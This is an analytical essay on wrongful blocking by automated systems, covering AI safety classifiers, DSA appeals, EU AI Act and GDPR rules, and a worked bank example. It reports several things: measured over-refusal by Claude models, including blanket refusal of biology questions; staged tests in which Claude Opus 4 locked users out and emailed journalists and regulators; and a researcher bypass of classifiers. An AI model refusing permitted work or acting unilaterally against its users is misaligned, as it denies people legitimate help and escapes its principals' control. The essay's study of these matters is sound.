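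Independent reviewers can provide a better check if they can see what the user posted. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that hear disputes under the DSA, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The center disagreed with the platform in 65% of cases about content removed under rules on restricted goods and services. But in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed.

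Courthouse News reported that the center rules for the user by default when a platform withholds the content. This stops platforms from winning by staying silent, but a default ruling is not evidence that the suspension was wrong. A suspension harms the user far more than the loss of one post, and outsiders are less able to check it than any other decision.

A platform that loses such a case must normally pay the dispute body's fees. Users can also seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but a mistaken suspension is not necessarily a breach if the platform gave its reasons and handled the complaint properly.

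### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Companies that offer AI models also block some user requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers for dangerous content. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

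Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype, whose designers had prioritized blocking dangerous requests, refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude.ai website. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

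For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers set limits on false positives and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked their priorities similarly.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 1 in 2,000. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% their comparison table gives for the previous generation on production traffic. The researchers also contrast it with the earlier 0.38%, which would make the fall almost 90%, but that figure counts conversations, each of which may contain many queries, and comes from classifiers that followed different rules.

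Two intermediate designs flagged even less traffic, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design used less compute and let fewer attacks through, but refused slightly more queries. Its first stage, a check that uses very little compute, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, and the system refuses about 1 in 110 of those queries.

The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including any that the system was right to refuse. It is reassuring for most users, because at most about 1 harmless query in 2,000 can have triggered the classifier. But it does not show how many refusals were correct, and most could be wrong, as in the earlier example of rare emergencies. If 1 query in 100,000 were dangerous and the system caught every one, 49 of every 50 refusals would still be mistakes.

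### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic set a much lower threshold for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. It said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and a session may contain many requests.

When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. A less capable model's answer usually does less harm than a refusal, so Anthropic can justify switching models on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse. But on Anthropic's API, a flagged request gets no answer unless the customer has set up this fallback.

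Many of the wrongful interventions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that the company blocked almost all biology requests at first because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic and refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

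That reasoning fits the threshold formula, but 5% is an average, and the low threshold affects some users more than others. A biologist may hardly be able to use the model, while a mathematician may never trigger the safeguards.

Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards stricter after Amazon researchers found a way past them. The US government learned of the bypass and, three days after the model's launch, imposed export controls that barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The company argued that weaker models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, but it trained a new classifier against the technique and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

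Users who had complained about biology waited longer, until August 7, when Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. That figure is a share of the earlier fallbacks, so it can't be used to calculate how many harmless requests the model still reroutes. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a less capable model, now Opus 5.

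Anthropic at first restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the users affected. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and that it can target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives. After protests, it made the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), warning that users might see more false positives as a result.

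The change was probably right even if errors increased. Users could not report wrongful interventions they did not know about, so the company had lost one of the best ways to check its claim that they were few.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can now report a mistaken block, or turn off automatic switching to edit a blocked request and try again. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a block.

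To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer. It does this in biology and two other categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. A few users will still be charged for requests that it blocks by mistake.

For the less capable Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks a narrower range of requests and also considers how trustworthy an account appears. Considering trustworthiness could reduce both errors, because dangerous requests are rarer among trusted users, but it may wrongly block new users more often.

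### Independent tests of refusals

Outsiders have measured much higher rates, largely because they tested subjects close to the forbidden ones. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is a small anonymous test from June 2026, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collects professional evaluators' results for Fable 5. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared models from many companies on protein design. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from students defending computer networks in a competition.

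| Who measured | Models | Share refused or rerouted | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous test | Claude Fable 5 | 36% | 120 academic questions in eight subjects |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | About 8% | Tasks in a general index of AI ability |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | About 35% | Long tasks for AI agents |
| Weidener and colleagues | 19 models | 0.1% to 94.6%, depending on the model | 141 protein-design requests, each made five times |
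| Campbell and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 12.2% | 2,390 cyberdefense requests |

The 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. Fable 5's safeguards blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked only 11 of 15 in virology, which is much closer to the risks the safeguards are meant to prevent. Opus 4.8 answered every question. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Anthropic's admission that it had blocked almost all biology.

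Even within one subject, how often a model blocks questions depends on the kind of question. The anonymous test found no blocks among 15 questions on computer security, whereas the evaluator Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

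A high refusal rate does not necessarily make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues wrote requests in sets of three, describing the same task for a harmless protein, a borderline one and one with dangerous uses. They scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless proteins from its rate for dangerous ones, so a model that refuses every request scores zero, as does one that refuses none.

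Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall. On this test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly refused more often than earlier versions but was no better at detecting dangerous requests, and its score was 65% lower. It refused 91.7% of attempts in a subset of 12 harmless prompts. The measure is imperfect because even the requests about dangerous proteins had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them was not always right.

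Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often make false claims of this kind, so the models may have learned to associate them with attacks. Newer models may behave differently, but anyone can type an explanation, so people who are wrongly blocked need a way to prove who they are.

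### Models that act against their users

A model that controls email or computer accounts can do more lasting harm than one that only refuses requests, since a person who is refused can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests in which the company gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer, and instructions to act boldly. The model often locked the users out of systems or emailed journalists and the authorities. In one scenario, it tried to alert US regulators to falsified drug-trial data.

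These situations were staged, so, like track tests of automatic brakes, they give no error rate for ordinary use. Anthropic warned that the behavior could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

That risk is serious because a model may have no way to check what it reads. Documents that seem to prove fraud may be drafts, training exercises or forgeries, and a model that relies on them alone has much the same weakness as the original MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. Serious crime is also rare, so most of the people the model accused could be innocent, and nobody could cancel a report to the police the way a driver can cancel automatic braking.

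Developers have since told their models not to do this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle. But it asks Claude to essentially rule this out for now, because the model's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and give whistleblowing as an example.

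Under both sets of instructions, a model can still decline to help. The companies have in effect set a very high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for refusing, which is sensible because a false report can do much more harm than a mistaken refusal. They also accept that a model will sometimes stay silent about a real crime. But these instructions apply only to the model, and the companies' staff may still call the police.

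### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI drew criticism in 2026 for not making such a call. On February 10, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to DW. The company had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the suspected shooter's account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers decided that she had broken the company's rules, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported that the chats described gun violence and that employees had argued over whether to contact the authorities.

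Roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that has publicly challenged OpenAI over the decision, so its version is not neutral. It also says OpenAI was cautious because too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, which is a real harm of wrongful intervention, though small compared with eight deaths.

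OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that she later opened a second one, which escaped detection. A ban can keep a company's product from being used in a crime, but it does little to protect anyone if the user can open another account.

The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that it had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring cases to the police, and Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, said the new rules would have covered the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to set up direct contacts with Canadian authorities.

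The new threshold would have caught this case, but OpenAI wrote it with this case in mind. How many other people it will catch matters more. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the users it refers would otherwise carry out an attack, and that the police could prevent half of those attacks. The police would have to investigate 2,000 people for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if an investigation meant a careful conversation, but fewer would if armed officers came to the door. Outsiders could judge the threshold much better if OpenAI published how many users it refers and how many of them the police consider dangerous.

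Unlike most missed interventions, this one left a detailed record because software had flagged the account and employees had discussed it. A company that never looked for violent users would have had much less to explain. If the public blames companies only for dangers they detected and failed to report, companies will have a reason to report too many people or to stop looking.

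## What should be required of an AI system that may block people?

Two European laws restrict how software may block people, but neither covers every serious block. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a machine makes alone.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output and to stop the system safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in 2026. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. They must also inform the people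 whom the system helps to judge, the Bank of Finland notes.

Final authority therefore belongs to someone who works for the organization doing the blocking, not to the blocked person.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a blocked person the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. But an explanation does not lift the block or compensate the person for it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, published an argument that the right may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

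Much therefore depends on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* counts software that flags applications for public benefits as possible fraud, even if a caseworker makes the decision, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS would therefore be covered. Most private fraud detection would not be covered, because the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats fraud-detection systems as generally not high-risk. It also excludes software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid.

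These exclusions are hard to justify given the harm a block can do. A wrongly frozen bank account can keep someone from paying rent, just as losing benefits can. EMA (2025), a trade body for payment companies, argued that fraud and money-laundering checks serve a legitimate purpose and that the rules should focus on direct threats to people's rights. But checks with a legitimate purpose can still block the wrong people.

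Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act so that the rules apply to high-risk uses such as benefits and credit scoring from December 2, 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

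Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A lender could therefore introduce credit-scoring software in November 2027 and keep using it for years without having to comply.

### The SCHUFA judgment

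In general, Article 22 of the GDPR already prohibits decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

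The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) broadened the meaning of "decision" in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her credit score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

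In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the agency could escape the rule on automated decisions because it did not refuse the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks.

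The ruling relied on a finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A firm whose staff sometimes depart from the machine's result may therefore fall outside Article 22, but the judgment does not establish how often they would have to depart from it.

| Block | High-risk under the AI Act? | Within GDPR Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a person's benefit claim as fraud | Yes | Only if officials rely heavily on the flag |
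| A low credit score leads a bank to refuse a loan | Yes | Yes, if the bank relies heavily on the score |
| Fraud software freezes a person's bank account | Generally no | Yes if it acts alone and the effect is serious, but a contract or law may permit it |
| Fraud software freezes a company's payments | Generally no | No, because the GDPR protects only individuals |
| An AI model refuses a biologist's question | Generally no | Probably not, because the effect is rarely serious enough |

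The Commission has also proposed making it easier to use automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, said this would move away from the general ban on such decisions. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The wider GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case described them in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

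Six further requirements could fill some of the gaps.

### Publish both error rates

An operator should publish how many cases its system examined, how many it blocked, how many of those blocks were wrong, and how many real dangers it missed. The Virginia Tech researchers set a precedent by reporting trucks' false activations per hour of driving.

A regulator should choose the denominators for error rates, because an operator can make the same errors look rare or common by changing the denominator. A system that wrongly blocks 1 payment in 10,000 sounds reliable, but a company that makes 1,000 payments a month would have one wrongly blocked about every ten months.

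Missed dangers are much harder to count than wrongful blocks. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous and the system catches 90% of the dangerous cases, only about 1 in 100,000 of the cases it allows is dangerous. Investigators could check thousands of allowed cases at random and find no dangerous ones. For rare dangers, operators need to run staged tests, as carmakers do, and should state that the miss rate comes from tests. Criminals might learn from detailed figures, but they would learn little from overall totals, and the operator could give the test cases only to the regulator.

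### Limit blocks that are hard to undo

The redesigned MCAS can never push an airplane's nose down harder than the pilot can counter. An AI system's power could likewise depend on how easily people can recover from its mistakes. For example, a system with only moderate evidence might delay a transaction but not close the account.

But a block that is easy to lift can still do permanent harm. The Philadelphia researchers could restore a patient's access to an antibiotic with one phone call, but an infection might have become untreatable while the patient waited. Reversibility should therefore be judged by what the person has lost by the time the block ends, not by how easily the operator can lift it.

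Allowing an action can also be irreversible. For example, a bank that allows a fraudulent transfer may never recover the money. In such cases, a short, narrow block is often the best choice because it keeps both options open while someone checks. The block should expire automatically unless the operator renews it.

### Get independent evidence before severe action

The AI Act has a precedent for this in its rules on remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing faces at a distance. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can do some of the worst harm.

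Two people may also repeat the machine's mistake if they see the name it suggested before checking the same blurred photograph. According to HumanXAI (2026), Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 found evidence that human oversight often works poorly, partly because people rely too much on automated results.

The second piece of evidence should therefore come from a source that the machine did not use, such as a phone call or an original document. Operators can test reviewers by secretly adding known errors to the cases they review. If reviewers approve most of those errors, they are not providing an independent check.

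Waiting for more evidence may let an attack succeed, but a short, narrow block can cover the delay.

### Release people before the harm grows

The Digital Services Act gives users a way to appeal, but an appeal helps only if it is decided in time. Some of the people Michigan accused in 2013 waited about a decade for compensation. The deadline for deciding an appeal should depend on how fast the harm grows, so it might be an hour for medicine, a day for wages and several weeks for an old blog post.

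An operator that can't afford to review its blocks in time should block less. Operators will object that quick reviews are expensive and that guilty people will use them too. The expense is a weak objection, because slow reviews save the operator money by prolonging the harm to people it wrongly blocked.

The risk of abuse is more serious. Lifting a block should therefore require proof of identity that an honest person can easily provide but an impostor cannot, such as answering a call to a number the operator already had on file. Where the danger is grave, an operator that needs to keep a block in place longer could ask someone outside the company to approve it.

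### Give blocked people the records

To contest a block, people need evidence like that from the aircraft recorders that let investigators reconstruct what a machine did. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says an explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

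An AI system that may block people should record each action as it happens, along with the time, the evidence used, the software version, and whether a person reviewed it. An explanation that a company writes after a complaint may leave out what went wrong. With the record, someone whom the system confused with a person of the same name could show that the evidence was about somebody else.

A person who has been blocked usually needs to see the facts the system used, rather than the formula that combined them. Companies may object, as SCHUFA did, that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and disclosing a fraud detector's rules would also help criminals avoid it. A court or regulator can instead examine the formula in private. Sometimes even the facts would alert a real criminal. An operator that withholds them for this reason should have to justify that decision to an outside authority.

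### Name in advance who pays

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a precedent. It requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a checklist for assigning these responsibilities. But they cover only risk management within the company, not compensation for people outside it.

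People should know in advance which company to claim from if a system wrongly blocks them. If a bank uses another firm's software, the simplest rule is for the bank to pay its customer and then recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. Otherwise, each company may blame the other while the customer waits for payment.

Critics of AI regulation may fear that paying for wrongful blocks would make systems block too rarely. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the AI Act for overregulation and "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems." Her complaint is about the law's general burden, but the threshold formula supports the narrower worry about compensation. An operator that pays for every wrongful block and nothing for missed dangers minimizes its costs by blocking people only when it is certain.

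Operators should be required to pay the same share of the harm from wrongful blocks as of the harm from missed dangers. If they pay a tenth of each, the ratio between the two costs stays the same, and so does the best threshold for blocking. This is difficult when nobody can observe the missed dangers, but excusing operators from paying for wrongful blocks would recreate the incentive that Michigan had to accuse too many people.

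### Where the comparison with brakes fails

Hardly any driver wants to hit a truck, so a car can reasonably treat a hard press on the accelerator as a sign that the driver disagrees with its braking. A bank has less reason to trust an objection to a blocked payment, because a thief will also insist that the bank is wrong. If the bank offered a simple override, thieves would use it, while some honest customers would never find it. Unlike road hazards, adversaries also change their methods once they learn what triggers a block, so last year's error rates may no longer apply.

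Because criminals might abuse an override, a blocked person usually needs someone to review the decision rather than a way to override it themselves. The same risk limits how much an operator can publish or disclose. But operators can also use it as an excuse to refuse any appeal, so they should have to show which particular disclosure or release would help criminals.

Some AI systems are also meant to prevent disasters far larger than a car crash. If failing to block a dangerous person were a million times as harmful as blocking an innocent one, the formula would justify blocking anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Nearly everyone blocked near that threshold would be innocent. An operator could use the formula to defend almost any block by imagining a bad enough disaster.

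The formula partly guards against this because it includes only the harm that a block would prevent. If a biology student can find the same answer in a textbook, refusing to answer prevents almost nothing, however terrible the misuse would be. Operators should therefore have to explain both how bad the disaster would be and how a block would stop it.

Catastrophes are so rare that experience reveals little about whether a blocking system prevents them. Ten years without one are statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly one every three years. They don't show that the system prevented a catastrophe, or that the system was unnecessary. Tests can show whether the system detects dangerous requests, but not how many people would otherwise have carried out an attack.

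The last difference is scale. A misaligned radar makes one car brake wrongly, but a bad update to an online service can block millions of people on the same day. Cars and airplanes increasingly share this problem, as Airbus's L104 software showed. An AI operator should keep a working older version to return to, as Airbus did, try changes on a few users first, and stop the rollout if blocks rise sharply.

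### Example: freezing a company's payments

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent hold single outgoing payments, or freeze all of a company's outgoing payments, for 10,000 companies. Neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor GDPR Article 22 would normally apply, so the bank's regulator or its contracts would have to impose the six requirements.

All the figures here are invented. The companies make a million payments a month, of which 100 are made by intruders who have taken over an account. The agent flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments, or about 1,000. So only about 8% of its flags are right.

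An intruder's first payment is worth €50,000. If the bank holds it but does not freeze the account, the intruder steals another €100,000. A hold costs an honest company €10 an hour, and a freeze costs it €500 an hour.

The bank can also run a second check, such as asking other banks about the account receiving the money. It confirms 90% of the real attacks the agent flags and 5% of its false alarms, and its errors are independent of the agent's. When the check confirms a flag, the chance of an attack rises from 8% to 62%.

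| What the agent does | Hours before an honest company is free | Wrongful freezes a month | Cost to honest companies | Money stolen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | €0 | €15.0 million | €15.0 million |
| Freezes after every flag | 24 | 1,000 | €12.0 million | €1.5 million | €13.5 million |
| Only holds the flagged payment | 24 | 0 | €0.2 million | €10.5 million | €10.7 million |
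| Holds, then freezes if the second check agrees | 24 | 50 | €0.8 million | €2.4 million | €3.2 million |
| Holds, then freezes if the second check agrees | 2 | 50 | €0.07 million | €2.4 million | €2.5 million |
| Freezes after every flag | 2 | 1,000 | €1.0 million | €1.5 million | €2.5 million |

**Reversibility and independent evidence.** With a 24-hour release, freezing is better than holding only when the chance of an attack is above about 10.5%. The chance is lower than that after a single flag, but far higher once the second check confirms the flag. A hold is justified above only about 0.5%, so the agent can hold a payment on its own evidence.

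If the bank frees honest companies within two hours, the threshold for a freeze falls to about 1%, and freezing after every flag costs about the same in total as waiting for the second check. Waiting is still fairer, because freezing after every flag would freeze honest companies 1,000 times a month instead of 50 and shift nearly €1 million of the harm onto them.

A faster release must also keep intruders out. Cutting the release time from 24 hours to two saves honest companies about €760,000 a month. If more than about five of the 81 intruders the bank had blocked persuaded it to let them back in, they would steal more than that. The bank should therefore call a person the company named when it opened the account, rather than trust an email that an intruder could have sent.

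Some freezes, such as one on payday, cost much more than the average of €500 an hour. The agent could still let through wage and rent payments to accounts the company has paid for years, since an intruder gains little from those payments.

**Error rates.** With the second check, the bank wrongly freezes a company once in 20,000 payments, or once a month for every 200 customers. At that rate, about 6% of customers would be wrongly frozen each year if none were frozen twice. The bank should publish both rates, along with the share of attacks its agent misses, which is 10%. It can count missed attacks fairly well because companies notice when their money is gone.

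When the agent freezes a company's account, the bank should give the company a record of the time of the freeze, the payment that caused it, the facts behind both checks and the name of the team that can lift the freeze. The bank can withhold the exact rules the agent uses to spot intruders.

With the second check and a two-hour release, compensating honest companies in full for wrongful blocks would cost the bank €69,000 a month, or about 7 cents a payment. The bank should promise this compensation in its contracts, since the Product Liability Directive does not cover a purely financial loss of this kind. But if the bank paid only for wrongful blocks, it could save the €69,000 by turning the agent off, and intruders would then steal €15 million a month instead of €2.4 million. If it paid a tenth of the losses from both wrongful blocks and theft, turning the agent off would raise its monthly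 bill from about €250,000 to €1.5 million.

A faulty update could still undo all this. If it raised the rate of false flags from 0.1% to 1%, the bank's staff would have to deal with about 10,000 flags a month instead of 1,100, and the release time might grow from two hours to 48. The agent would then cost honest companies about €16.6 million a month, more than intruders would steal if the bank had no agent. If the bank tried the update on 1% of its customers first, it would see about 23 false flags in the first week instead of the usual two, and could restore the old version before the queue grew.
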